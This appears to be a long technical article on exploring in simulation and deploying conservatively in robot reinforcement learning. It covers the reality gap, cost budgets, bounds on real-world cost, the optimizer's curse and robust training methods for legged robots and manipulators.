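# Exploring in Simulation and Deploying Conservatively: How Far Simulated Safety Carries into the Real World

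## What it means to explore in simulation and act cautiously in the world

Exploring in simulation and deploying conservatively is a way of building robots and driving systems that learn by trial and error. The system makes its dangerous mistakes inside a simulator, a program that computes how a machine and its surroundings would respond to each command. Engineers then run only a cautious version of the learned behaviour on the real machine. The approach belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and shifts towards actions that score well. Much of the appeal is that a simulated fall breaks nothing. But no simulator matches the world exactly, so behaviour that was safe in simulation can still do harm in the real world.

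Walking robots are a simple example of this procedure. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) taught the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross rough ground, slopes and stairs by running 4,096 simulated copies at once on a single graphics processor. Whenever a copy's body touched something, the program counted a crash and restarted that copy. In under 20 minutes they had a controller that climbed 20-centimetre simulated steps almost every time. By then the copies had taken a total of about 147 million control steps, or about 34 days of simulated practice at 50 steps a second.

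The team froze the controller so that it no longer learned on the physical robot, and sent its outputs straight to the motors with no filter or safety check. The real robot builds its map of the terrain from laser scans, and flaws in that map made the controller less reliable than it had been in simulation, mainly at high speed. As a precaution, the team capped the commanded speed at 0.6 metres per second.

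ANYbotics, the company that makes ANYmal, now trains on four times as much simulated experience. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) ran 8,192 simulated copies for about 590 million steps. Their best finished controllers still failed, meaning the torso hit something, in roughly 5 to 7 percent of simulated rough-terrain episodes. Those failures did no physical harm, but the same rate on a real steel staircase would mean a failure about once in every 14 to 20 climbs, and any such failure could break the robot or injure a bystander.

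### Reward, cost and a budget

Researchers call such a controller a policy, which is the rule a system uses to choose an action based on what it observes. ANYmal's policy takes in the robot's speed, its joint positions and 108 measurements of the ground nearby, and outputs a target position for each joint. Exploration means trying actions with uncertain results to learn from them. The reward is the number that scores each step.

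Rudin and colleagues built their reward from nine weighted terms. Most of the reward came from moving at the commanded speed. Knocking a knee or shank against something incurred a penalty, but one collision subtracted only a thousandth of the reward for perfect speed-keeping in the same step. With a penalty of this sort, training will favour a policy that causes harm whenever the resulting gain in speed reward outweighs the penalty. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give this as a reason to track harm separately from reward.

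The cost is a number that records harm or rule-breaking at each step. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple cost for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. It is 1 at any step where a joint has gone past three quarters of the way to its limit, and 0 otherwise. This cost is meant to keep the legs from striking each other, and it uses joint angles because the real robot measures them accurately.

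The standard model that combines the two numbers is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It asks for the policy π that solves

**maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d**

Here J(π) is the policy's expected total reward, C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the cost budget. The goal is to do the task as well as possible while keeping expected harm within a fixed limit. Both totals usually discount the future by multiplying the reward or cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some γ slightly below 1. Even a γ close to 1 can heavily discount events only seconds away. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a collision two seconds from now counts for about 37 percent as much as a collision now.

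Two properties of the formula limit what "safe" can mean here. First, C(π) is an average, so a policy that has zero cost in nine runs out of ten and ten times the budget in the other satisfies the constraint exactly. Second, the cost covers only what its designers included. Ovinnikov and colleagues used a cost that counted shank contacts but not foot contacts to decide which simulated situations the robot should practise most. On real hardware, shank collisions fell to about 11 per 100 crossings of a raised step, compared with 29 for the strongest competing method in simulation, but foot scuffs rose from about 14 to 29.

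### The reality gap

A simulator approximates the world with equations, and its builders have to choose what to leave out. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of batteries, which simulators rarely model even though a draining battery weakens every motor on the robot. The reality gap, or sim-to-real gap, is any difference between simulator and world that changes what a policy does or causes. The paper distinguishes it from the performance gap, which is the difference between a particular policy's results in simulation and in the world. The distinction is useful because the same flawed simulator may be badly wrong about a sprinting policy but hardly wrong at all about a slow one.

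*Physical AI* (2026) divides the reality gap into four parts. A dynamics gap means that bodies, motors or surfaces move differently from their simulated versions. ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, which are hard to model by hand, so Rudin and colleagues simulated them with a neural network. An observation gap means that sensor readings differ from the simulated ones, as ANYmal's terrain map did. A distribution gap means that the robot meets situations that training never covered. An objective gap means that success in the simulator differs from success in the real task. For example, a simulator may count a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture.

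Engineers commonly address the dynamics and observation gaps with domain randomization, which means training a policy across many simulated worlds with randomly chosen physical or visual parameters. The simulated ANYmal robots, for example, walked on floors of varying slipperiness, read noisy sensors and took a random shove every ten seconds. Engineers hope that a policy that copes with all of these worlds will also cope with the real one. Zero-shot transfer means running the policy on the real system without further training there.

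### Three promises that are easy to run together

A claim that a robot "learned safely in simulation" can contain up to three promises, and they rest on very different grounds.

One promise of simulation is that nobody gets hurt while the system explores and learns. This holds however bad the simulator is. A simulator with the wrong gravity would teach ANYmal the wrong movements, but it would injure no one. Wendl and colleagues study robots that keep learning in the real world, where the policy has to stay within its cost budget in every episode, including the first, when it has had the least training. Simulation removes that requirement as long as all the learning happens there.

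Another promise is compliance in simulation, which means that training produces a policy whose simulated cost is within budget. Optimisation can fail to achieve this. As and colleagues set the budget to zero for a simulated race car, and their training algorithm never settled on a policy that met it. But engineers can check compliance directly by running the finished policy in the simulator as often as they like. Because the promise is only about the simulator, the result doesn't depend on whether the simulator resembles the world.

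What the public cares about is compliance in the world. Write the two costs as Cₛᵢₘ(π) and Cᵣₑₐₗ(π). The policy, the definition of cost and the budget are the same in both, and only the physics and the sensors differ. Training measured Cₛᵢₘ(π) ≤ d. The claim at deployment is Cᵣₑₐₗ(π) ≤ d, and to get from one to the other takes an extra premise about how far the simulator errs. If that premise is false, the conclusion has no support, even though nobody came to harm in training and the simulated cost was under budget. As and colleagues saw this on the Go1, where policies trained with plain domain randomization kept within the budget in simulation and broke it on the robot. (How large such errors can get is a separate question.)

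Aljalbout and colleagues point out that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, since a policy can tolerate some mismatch. For safety, the premise only requires that the simulator not understate this policy's cost by more than the slack left in the budget. A simulator that exaggerates every danger would meet this requirement, but it would produce an overly cautious robot. Measuring cost on the real system removes the need for the premise, but then the simulator is no longer the evidence for safety.

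### What "conservative" can refer to

Engineers use the word "conservative" for precautions at three different points in the process.

A safety margin in training makes the policy more cautious than the simulator alone would require. For instance, SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, penalizes the policy wherever randomized simulators predict different outcomes. Nothing monitors the robot after training, so all the caution has to come from the policy, and that caution is only as good as the estimate of where the simulator is unreliable.

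A run-time restriction leaves the policy unchanged but limits what it can do on the machine. ANYmal's speed cap is one example. Another is the fallback used by Wendl and colleagues, who let an ambitious policy act until its predicted cost threatens to exceed the budget, then hand control to a cautious policy, which may itself come from a simulator. A fallback must detect danger in time and have a safe alternative to switch to. Some rules can be applied either in training or on the machine. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) notes that unconstrained policies still cause joint collisions, overloaded motors and slipping on real ground, and adds a layer of hard and soft constraints that engineers can define at either stage.

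A test before release decides whether a policy is deployed, without changing the policy or its actions. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) start with a baseline policy, already running on the real system and accepted as safe, and a candidate policy, trained in simulation to replace it. They use the baseline's real-world records to compute an upper bound on the candidate's real-world cost, and release the candidate only if that bound is within the limit. If the simulator is poor, a candidate needs more real data to pass, but the guarantee still holds. They argue that a method like SPiDR gives a guarantee about the training procedure, whereas operators need one about the specific policy they are considering.

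A careful project might well use all of these precautions together. They are poor substitutes for one another. A policy with a generous training margin may still fail a release test, and a policy that passed the test may still meet a situation in which only a run-time restriction would help. When a company calls its deployment conservative, it is worth asking which of these precautions it means.

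### From a proposal to the usual method

The idea entered the AI safety literature in 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed safe exploration among the field's practical problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They noted that common exploration strategies make no attempt to avoid disaster, because they pick actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically. Engineers could hard-code a defence, such as a routine that makes a helicopter gain altitude whenever it is too close to the ground, but this works only when the designers know in advance everything that could go wrong. They suggested several alternatives, including "simulated exploration", in which an agent learns about danger in a simulator and then explores more conservatively in the world. They wrote that "it might be possible" to do this, but expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary,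 because simulators cannot capture many complex situations perfectly.

The proposal lacked a good way to cross the reality gap, and domain randomization supplied one within a year or so. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector on crude computer-generated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. They hypothesized that with enough variety, the real world would look like one more variation. The detector located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation.

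Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, did the same for physics. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 parameters, including the masses of the arm's segments, the puck's friction and the delay between actions. The policy had a memory, so it could infer the physics of its environment from the last few movements. It worked on the real arm with no further training. They were partly motivated by a problem now called simulator exploitation, in which a policy scores well by relying on something true only in the simulator.

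Neither experiment tested safety. Tobin and colleagues measured distances on a table, and Peng and colleagues rewarded the arm for getting the puck close enough to its target, with no safety cost or budget. Domain randomization is known for making robots succeed at tasks, but that success is little evidence of how often they do harm along the way. As and colleagues call it the de facto tool for moving policies from simulator to robot, and add that it provides no safety guarantee.

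Practice has also moved away from the 2016 proposal in one respect. Amodei and colleagues imagined a system that would keep exploring in the world, but more carefully. Rudin and colleagues stopped all exploration once their system was on hardware. This is safer in an obvious way, but the real robot's experience never corrects the policy.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reports that nearly all modern locomotion research trains in simulation first and then moves to hardware. A stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions to learn, which on a physical two-legged robot would mean months of continuous operation, with parts wearing out and someone always standing by to pick it up. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, anticipated a shift towards training directly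 in the real world, because things like collaboration with humans are so hard to simulate. That shift had not happened two years later, at least for walking robots.

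## How a policy that is safe in simulation can be unsafe in reality

Most walking robots learn in simulation, so the claim that they are safe depends on the simulator not understating the harm they would do in reality by too much. The remedy depends on what is wrong with the simulator. Engineers can correct a wrong friction value by measuring it, but they need a new model if a mechanism is missing. If the simulator doesn't count a certain kind of harm at all, more accurate physics won't help.

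### Seven kinds of mismatch

In the mildest case, the simulator has the right equations, and engineers have randomized each parameter over a range that includes its real value. The policy can still be unsafe, because standard domain randomization keeps the average cost over all the simulated worlds within budget, while the robot works in only one world. Suppose 95 percent of the simulated floors are dry, with an expected cost of 4, and 5 percent are icy, with an expected cost of 30. The average is 5.3, which meets a budget of 5.4. But a robot working on the icy floor of a cold store would have an expected cost of 30, more than five times the budget. *Physical AI* makes the related point that a range is of little use if training almost never samples values near the true one. Very broad ranges do not solve the problem, since they tend to produce cautious policies that still fail in the ways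 seen on deployment.

The real value can also lie outside the range. Engineers often set ranges from measurements, some of which provide very little information. Slow movements in free space barely test how quickly a motor responds, and different combinations of motor strength and payload can produce nearly identical recordings. A value can also drift out of range after deployment. For example, Aljalbout and colleagues explain that battery voltage drops under load and changes with the battery's temperature and age. A robot accelerating hard on an old battery may therefore lack torque that its simulated copies always had.

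If a simulator omits a physical mechanism, adjusting its parameters won't fix the model. *Physical AI* gives the hypothetical example of a fleet of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site, the robots grasp the handle correctly and then stall, but when engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, the robot opens the drawer easily. Using a force-sensing gripper, they then find that the real drawer has a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated one lacks. Randomizing the drawer's friction would never have produced a catch. Simulators are especially likely to omit physics when modeling contact between objects. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), many simplify contact and use coarse time steps to save computation, and the resulting motion can look plausible while being physically inconsistent with what a real robot does. Simulations can also omit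 safety features, such as the virtual walls that laboratories commonly put around real robots to block certain movements. A policy trained without those walls may react badly to them.

Sensing is another source of trouble. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a dexterous robot hand, notes that simulators often supply exact object positions and joint angles. A real hand has to estimate object positions from cameras, despite calibration errors, changing light and blocked views. Engineers can add noise in simulation, but it has to resemble the real sensor's errors. Many simulators use random noise of a fixed size, whereas a real depth camera's errors vary with distance and surface, and persist from one reading to the next. A policy can average out independent errors over a few readings, but not errors that persist.

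Other people's behaviour is even harder to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that simulators typically reduce people to simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions, and that a policy could exploit errors in these assumptions. For example, if simulated pedestrians always step aside, a delivery robot may learn that driving straight at them is the fastest way through a crowd. People also respond to how the robot behaves, so records of their behaviour around a cautious robot may be a poor guide to how they will behave around an aggressive one.

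A policy can also fail because it starts from an unfamiliar situation. The simulator in Tangri and Calliess may differ from the world in how one state leads to the next and in where runs begin. A difference in starting states can matter even if the simulated physics is perfect. A robot that began every simulated run upright on level ground may have learned little about what to do when someone switches it on halfway down a ramp.

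The last kind of mismatch is harm that the simulator never records as cost. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines safety broadly for robots that handle objects. Its definition includes avoiding physical damage and injury, but also keeping a task's steps in a safe order, stopping when continuing is no longer justifiable, and not acting on hazardous or misunderstood instructions. The cost that As and colleagues used for the Go1, which counts joints near their limits, covers a small part of this.

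In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand in simulation to push a ball into a goal. They rewarded getting the ball in and lightly penalized fast or jerky movement, but did not penalize rubbing the fingers on the table. One of the resulting policies dragged its fingers along the real table and damaged the little finger. More accurate physics alone would not have added that harm to the score. Measuring Cᵣₑₐₗ(π) on the robot would not reveal an omitted harm either, because the real cost uses the same definition as the simulated one.

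### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues prove a limit on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost when the dynamics are wrong. Their Lemma 4.1, in slightly simplified notation, is

**Cᵣₑₐₗ(π) ≤ average Cₛᵢₘ(π) + γL / (1 − γ) × average D(s, a)**

The first term on the right is the policy's expected cost in simulation, averaged over the randomized simulators. Ordinary training keeps this cost within budget. The second term is an allowance for error and has three parts.

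D(s, a) is the mismatch between the simulator and the world when the policy takes action a in state s. Each gives a probability distribution over the next state, and D is the Wasserstein distance between them. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If a foot always lands in one place in simulation and always lands 2 centimetres from there in reality, D is 2 centimetres. The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, with earlier steps counting for more, so even large simulator errors about the far side of a room don't affect the bound for a policy that never goes there in simulation.

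L is the most that the expected future cost in the real world can change per unit of distance between two states, so it measures how much a small error can matter. A one-centimetre error hardly matters in the middle of a wide floor, but it can matter a great deal at the top of a staircase.

The factor γ/(1 − γ) reflects the horizon, meaning how far ahead costs still count. It is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99. L can also grow with the horizon, because a robot that enters a bad state may keep incurring costs at every later step. The allowance for a constant mismatch at every step can therefore grow with the square of the horizon. *Physical AI* reports a similar pattern for robots that learn by copying an expert. If a robot errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, its extra cost over T steps can be of order T²ε, because an early mistake takes it to states where it has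 no examples to follow.

The proof follows a simulated run one step at a time. At each step, it compares the expected future cost in the real world from the simulator's next state with that from the real next state. The two differ by at most L times D. The discounted sum of these differences along the run is the gap between the simulated and real costs.

The bound requires the future cost to change gradually from one state to a nearby one. But a tiny difference in a foot's position can determine whether it clears a step or catches on it and causes a fall, and in such cases L may be so large that the bound is useless. As and colleagues acknowledge that estimating L or D requires data from the real system.

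The lemma also assumes that the simulator and the world have the same states, starting conditions and cost function, and that the policy observes the state directly. These assumptions allow the simulator to have wrong parameters. They also allow it to omit some physics, as long as the state includes whatever the missing mechanism depends on, such as battery charge. The bound doesn't cover faulty sensors, new starting conditions or harms that the cost function doesn't record.

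### A three-state example

In Example A.1, As and colleagues also construct a tiny problem in which randomized training selects an unsafe policy. A robot begins in a start state and chooses either a bold action or a mild one. It then moves to a busy state, where the reward and cost are both 1 at every step, or to a quiet state, where both are 0, and it stays there forever. The bold action is more likely to lead to the busy state.

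With a discount γ of 0.9 and a mismatch of 0.1, the cost of entering the busy state is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. The budget in the example is 5.4.

| | Bold action | Mild action |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated chance of the busy state | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Real chance of the busy state | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Simulated reward | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Simulated cost | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Real cost | 6.3 | 5.4 |

In simulation both actions are within budget and the bold one earns more, so training chooses it. In the real world the bold action costs 6.3, about 17 percent over budget. The mild action would have been safe, since its real cost exactly equals the budget of 5.4. Randomized training rejects it because it earns less reward and the bold action is already within budget in simulation. Changing how often training draws each simulator does not help, because all the simulators share the same error. As and colleagues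 prove that the violation occurs for any mismatch above zero and up to 0.25, although a smaller mismatch produces a smaller violation.

In this example, the lemma's bound equals the bold action's real cost. The busy and quiet states are one unit apart and have future costs of 10 and 0, so L is 10. At the start, the simulator and the world differ in where 0.1 of the probability goes, so D is 0.1. After that they match. The start state has a tenth of the total weight, so the average mismatch is 0.01. The allowance is therefore 9 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.9, and the bound on the real cost is 5.4 + 0.9 = 6.3.

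For the mild action, the same calculation gives 4.5 + 0.9 = 5.4. An engineer who required the bound, rather than the simulated cost, to stay within budget would have rejected the bold action and kept the mild one. But making that distinction depends on knowing where the mismatch is. If the engineer knew only that D was at most 0.1 everywhere, the allowance would be 9, and the bounds would be 14.4 for the bold action and 13.5 for the mild one. Both exceed 9, the cost of entering the busy state for certain, so the engineer would reject both actions without learning which was safe.

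### Why optimisation makes the gap worse

Training in simulation makes a policy more likely to run into the simulator's errors, even when those errors stay the same, because it changes where the policy goes. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that has to reach a light bulb. In the real world a barrier blocks the direct route, but the simulator omits it. The original policy, learned from real demonstrations, goes around the barrier, but it is slow and sometimes misses the bulb. With further training in simulation, the policy learns the direct route, which is faster and scores better there, but on the real robot the arm hits the barrier.

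The missing barrier did no harm to the original policy, which never went near it. In terms of Lemma 4.1, D was large in one small region, but that region had no weight under the policy. Optimisation then moved the policy into that region, because a route through the missing barrier scores higher in simulation than a route around it. This kind of simulator exploitation requires no intent, because the algorithm keeps whatever raises the simulated score, whether the gain comes from skill or from a modelling error.

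Yu and colleagues saw the same thing on hardware. They took policies for a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand, which had learned eight tasks from human demonstrations, and trained them further in simulation without constraining them to stay close to their original behaviour. Average success rose from 1.8 to 61.8 percent in simulation but fell from 37.8 to 17.8 percent on the real robot. The original policies scored so low in simulation because the simulated tasks were deliberately more varied and difficult than the real ones. Even with that extra difficulty, the new policies relied on simulator errors.

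Some of the learned tricks were dangerous. In the ball-pushing task, the hand struck the table hard and trapped the ball in a way that worked only with the simulator's contact physics. This policy succeeded in 91 percent of simulated attempts and 20 percent of real ones. A policy for screwing in a light bulb reached 99.8 percent in simulation, but on the real robot it twisted so forcefully that it pulled the stand off the table. The team ran only 8 to 24 real trials per task, so the individual percentages are rough, and they measured success instead of a safety cost. Two of the eight tasks improved slightly. Still, the average moved in opposite directions in simulation and reality, and the team had tried 150 configurations of the unconstrained method, so careless tuning is an unlikely explanation. (Their remedy, a support constraint, belongs with the other restrictions on deployed policies.)

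Optimisation can select a policy whose cost the simulator understates, even without a missing barrier and even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 policies with the same real cost, and the simulator's estimate for each is that cost plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. If the engineer picks the policy with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 3.2 standard deviations too low on average, because the policies differ only in their errors. The understatement would be about 0.85 standard deviations with three policies, 2.5 with a hundred and 4.9 with a million.

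This is enough to let a policy that exceeds the budget pass a budget check. Suppose all 1,000 policies really cost 6, the budget is 5.4, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. About 115 policies will appear to be within budget even though none is, and the best will appear to cost about 4.4, well under the limit. Running each policy more often in the same simulator won't help, because these errors come from the simulator itself, not from too few runs.

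*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where people choose among options by comparing imperfect estimates of their value. A correction to that paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) confirms that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. A policy that is much safer than its rivals will usually be chosen because it is safer, so equal true costs are close to a worst case. Independent errors are also a pessimistic assumption, because similar policies tend to share the same errors. If the correlation between errors were 0.9, the selection effect would fall from 3.2 standard deviations to about one, but the shared part of the error would remain whichever policy was chosen.

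On the other hand, training is a far more thorough search than picking from a list. It repeatedly adjusts the policy to improve the simulated score, so it can find one large error in the simulator, such as a missing barrier, that a random selection of policies would probably miss. The 3.2 figure is only an illustration, and the effect can be larger.

Domain randomization has the same bias. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a policy trained on a finite sample of randomized worlds. If a policy is fixed in advance, its average score over the sample is an unbiased estimate of its average score over all possible worlds. But training chooses the policy after seeing the sample, and the best score on the sample is, on average, at least as high as the best score any policy could achieve across all worlds.

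They illustrate this with a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who wants to fly as low as possible and can adjust only the spring. If every world in the sample happens to be Mars, the optimal setting appears to give no flight at all. On Venus, where the spring is different, the same setting launches the person into the air. The expected bias falls as the sample grows, so training in more worlds helps. However, this argument assumes that the real world comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If the simulator never generates a barrier, for example, sampling more worlds won't add one.

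Making a simulator more accurate on average may not solve the problem either. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) notes that, when outcomes are random, a simulator that predicts better does not necessarily train a policy that performs better in the real world. The barrier example suggests one reason. A simulator that is exact everywhere except at the barrier has a very small average error, but optimisation will lead the policy to the barrier. *Physical AI* adds that a simulator fitted to one policy's recordings can stay wrong wherever that policy never went, and recommends collecting data on the behaviours that later policies are likely to try. For the robot arm, that would mean sending it towards the barrier, which is the kind of risk that simulation was supposed to avoid.

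### Rare disasters within an expected-cost budget

A policy can be unsafe in the ordinary sense even if the simulator is perfect. The budget limits only the average cost, so it can allow rare disasters. For example, a harm of 100 with a probability of 0.5 percent adds only 0.5 to the expected cost.

Suppose a delivery robot has a routine cost of 4.9 per run from minor bumps and a 0.5 percent chance per run of injuring someone, which its designers score as a cost of 100. Its expected cost is 5.4 per run, so it just meets a constraint that caps expected cost at 5.4. A second robot never injures anyone but fails the constraint because its routine cost is 5.5. Over 1,000 runs, the first robot would injure about five people, and the chance of at least one injury would be above 99 percent.

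Engineers could limit the average cost of the worst 1 percent of runs instead of the average over all runs. For the first delivery robot, half of those runs would include an injury, and their average cost would be about 55, which makes the danger obvious. But this limit relies more on the simulator's estimate of how often rare events happen. If the true chance of injury were 2 percent instead of the simulated 0.5 percent, the simulator would be off by only 1.5 percentage points, but the robot would injure four times as many people as predicted.

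Designers could also score an injury as 10,000 instead of 100. A 0.5 percent chance of injury would then add 50 to the expected cost and put the policy far over budget. But designers can do this only for harms they have thought of, and the higher score also makes the cost more sensitive to simulator error. If injuries account for most of L in Lemma 4.1, L grows about a hundredfold, and the simulator has to be about a hundred times more accurate to keep the allowance for error the same size.

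## Training in simulation with a safety margin

An engineer who expects the simulator to be wrong can make training stricter than the real budget requires, so that the finished policy has some room for error. The engineer has to decide which parameters to vary between simulated worlds, how widely to vary them, and how to turn the costs from all those worlds into a single limit. Each decision depends on a belief about how the real world differs from the simulator, which simulation alone cannot confirm.

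### Which parameters to randomize

Randomizing a simulator's physics during training improves safety very little if the randomized parameter is not the one that later changes. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) trained policies on five simulated tasks, such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart and making a four-legged figure run, then tested them in simulators with altered physics. A policy passed if it violated a safety constraint in no more than 100 of 1,000 steps on average. Policies trained in a single unaltered simulator passed in 51 percent of cases. Randomizing the parameter that the tests altered raised this to 76 percent, but randomizing a different one raised it to only 55 percent.

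With a real robot, nobody knows in advance which parameter will matter, and the simulator may not contain it. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review of how robot skills carry over to new settings, describes a 2018 experiment in which randomizing the physics was not enough to transfer a policy to a real four-legged robot. The team first had to improve their model of the motors, then randomized only what they were still unsure about. That order makes sense for safety too, because a better motor model removes an error that every simulated copy shared.

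### How widely to randomize them

Some methods choose the ranges automatically. OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube by starting with narrow ranges and widening them as the policy improved. Ranges set this way reflect how much variation the policy can handle, which may be more or less than the real world contains.

Other methods in the same review use real data to set the ranges. SimOpt adjusts them until simulated motions match recordings from the real robot. BayRn tries policies on the real robot and searches for the ranges that produce the highest real reward. This is a drawback for safety, because the policies run on the robot before anyone knows whether they are safe.

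Making every range very wide does not reliably avoid the problem. As and colleagues trained a policy on a simulated race car, randomizing a throttle parameter that controls how fast the car can go, first between 0.4 and 0.6 and eventually between 0.1 and 0.9. Even with the widest range, the policy broke the constraint in a second, more realistic simulator. The training simulator left out tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour, and no throttle value could make up for their absence. Widening a range also adds easy conditions along with hard ones. If the constraint applies to the average, a policy can satisfy it while still driving fast cars unsafely, because its safer driving in slow cars brings the average down.

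*Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists several theoretical results on domain randomization, including a bound on the sim-to-real gap when engineers draw the simulated worlds uniformly. Results like these describe how large the gap can be or how much data it takes to narrow it, but they do not guarantee that a particular policy will stay within a cost budget.

### The average, the bad tail or the worst world

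Once the engineer has chosen the worlds, the limit on cost can apply to the average over all of them, the average over the worst few, or the single worst one. The cold-store robot's policy was within budget on average over all the simulated floors, but it far exceeds the budget on the other two measures. The worst tenth of the floors are half icy and half dry, so their average cost is (30 + 4) / 2 = 17, and the cost on the worst floor is 30.

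Plain domain randomization limits only the average, whereas a robust CMDP limits the worst case. The engineer specifies a set U of possible worlds, and training looks for the policy that solves

**maximise the lowest J(π) in U, subject to the highest C(π) in U ≤ d**

If the real world belongs to U, a policy that satisfies this constraint is safe there, because its real cost cannot exceed its highest cost in U. Most people would want this guarantee, but it depends on the engineer's choice of U and is difficult to achieve.

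Training is difficult partly because the world where a policy earns the least reward may not be the one where it does the most harm. A delivery robot might earn the least when it carries a heavy load and do the most harm on an icy floor. Driving harder would help with the load but make the ice more dangerous. Standard training methods add the adjustment for reward to the adjustment for safety, and the two can cancel out even when a much better policy exists. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, proved that training can get stuck this way with as few as two worlds.

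They proposed setting a target for the reward and, at each update, improving only the reward or the cost, whichever was further from its target. They presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for a robust CMDP. An erratum to the paper withdraws that result because of an error in the proof. It adds that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can solve every case in reasonable time as the problems grow. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that even deciding whether any policy satisfies the worst-case constraint is NP-hard.

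Robust training can still be useful, because hardness results concern the worst cases and a particular robot may not be one of them. If U is a short list of simulators, an engineer can also run a finished policy in each and check whether the highest cost is within budget. But no known efficient method is guaranteed to find a policy that stays within budget in every simulator whenever one exists.

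### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Queeney and Benosman take a middle course with a method called risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU). It uses a risk measure, a rule for summarizing uncertain outcomes that can weight bad ones more heavily than good ones. RAMU needs only one training simulator because it creates the other possible worlds by altering that simulator's output.

When the simulator moves the robot from one state to the next, RAMU makes five altered copies of the new state by stretching or shrinking the change in each coordinate by up to 20 percent. A neural network estimates the future cost from each copy, and RAMU takes a weighted average of the estimates. With the settings used in the main experiments, the copy with the highest estimated cost gets about 46 percent of the weight and the one with the lowest gets about 6 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give each copy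 20 percent. RAMU treats reward in the same pessimistic way, giving the most weight to the lowest estimate.

In the altered simulators, RAMU's policies passed in 80 percent of cases. The same method with equal weights passed in 74 percent, so the extra caution added six percentage points. Randomizing the right parameter instead of the wrong one added 21. A rival method, which trained an adversary to occasionally take over the robot's actions, did about as well as RAMU, passing in 82 percent of cases, the highest rate among these methods.

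Queeney and Benosman also prove that RAMU is equivalent to preparing for the worst reweighting of the assumed worlds, within limits set by the risk measure. An unlikely world can therefore get much more weight than its assumed probability, but reweighting can't add a world that was assigned zero probability. In the example of the office drawer with a hidden catch, the simulator predicts that the drawer will slide open. RAMU would cover drawers that open to within 20 percent of the predicted distance, but never one that stays shut. Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that the method's safety depends on the user's choice of distribution and risk measure.

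### Disturbing the policy's actions

In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) perturb the policy's actions instead of the simulator's parameters. A random nudge to the steering can have much the same effect as a slippery floor, so a policy that stays safe despite the nudges may also cope with different physics. They first train a policy called the guide to move around safely with no particular task. The guide then supervises a student policy as it learns a task in a new environment, and takes over for the rest of a run as soon as the student incurs a safety cost.

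They disturb the guide's actions with random noise or with an adversary that tries to maximize cost. They also try rewarding the guide for acting less predictably. Because a guide with no task could stay safe by doing nothing, they reward it for covering distance.

The theorem assumes that the two environments share the same actions, that the guide receives all the information relevant to safety, that the possible new physics lies within some bound, and that the new cost budget is no tighter than the old one. Under these assumptions, there is a distance δ for which any guide that is safe in every world within δ of the training simulator is also safe in every possible new environment. Because the proof sets δ to the distance to the farthest of those environments, the theorem amounts to the reasonable claim that a guide is safe in the real world if it is safe throughout a region that contains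 the real world.

To use this result, an engineer would need to know how large the region is and how much disturbance in training would cover it. Zubia and colleagues note that theory links the strength of the disturbance to δ only in specific scenarios, and that if δ is too large, there may be no policy that is safe throughout the region.

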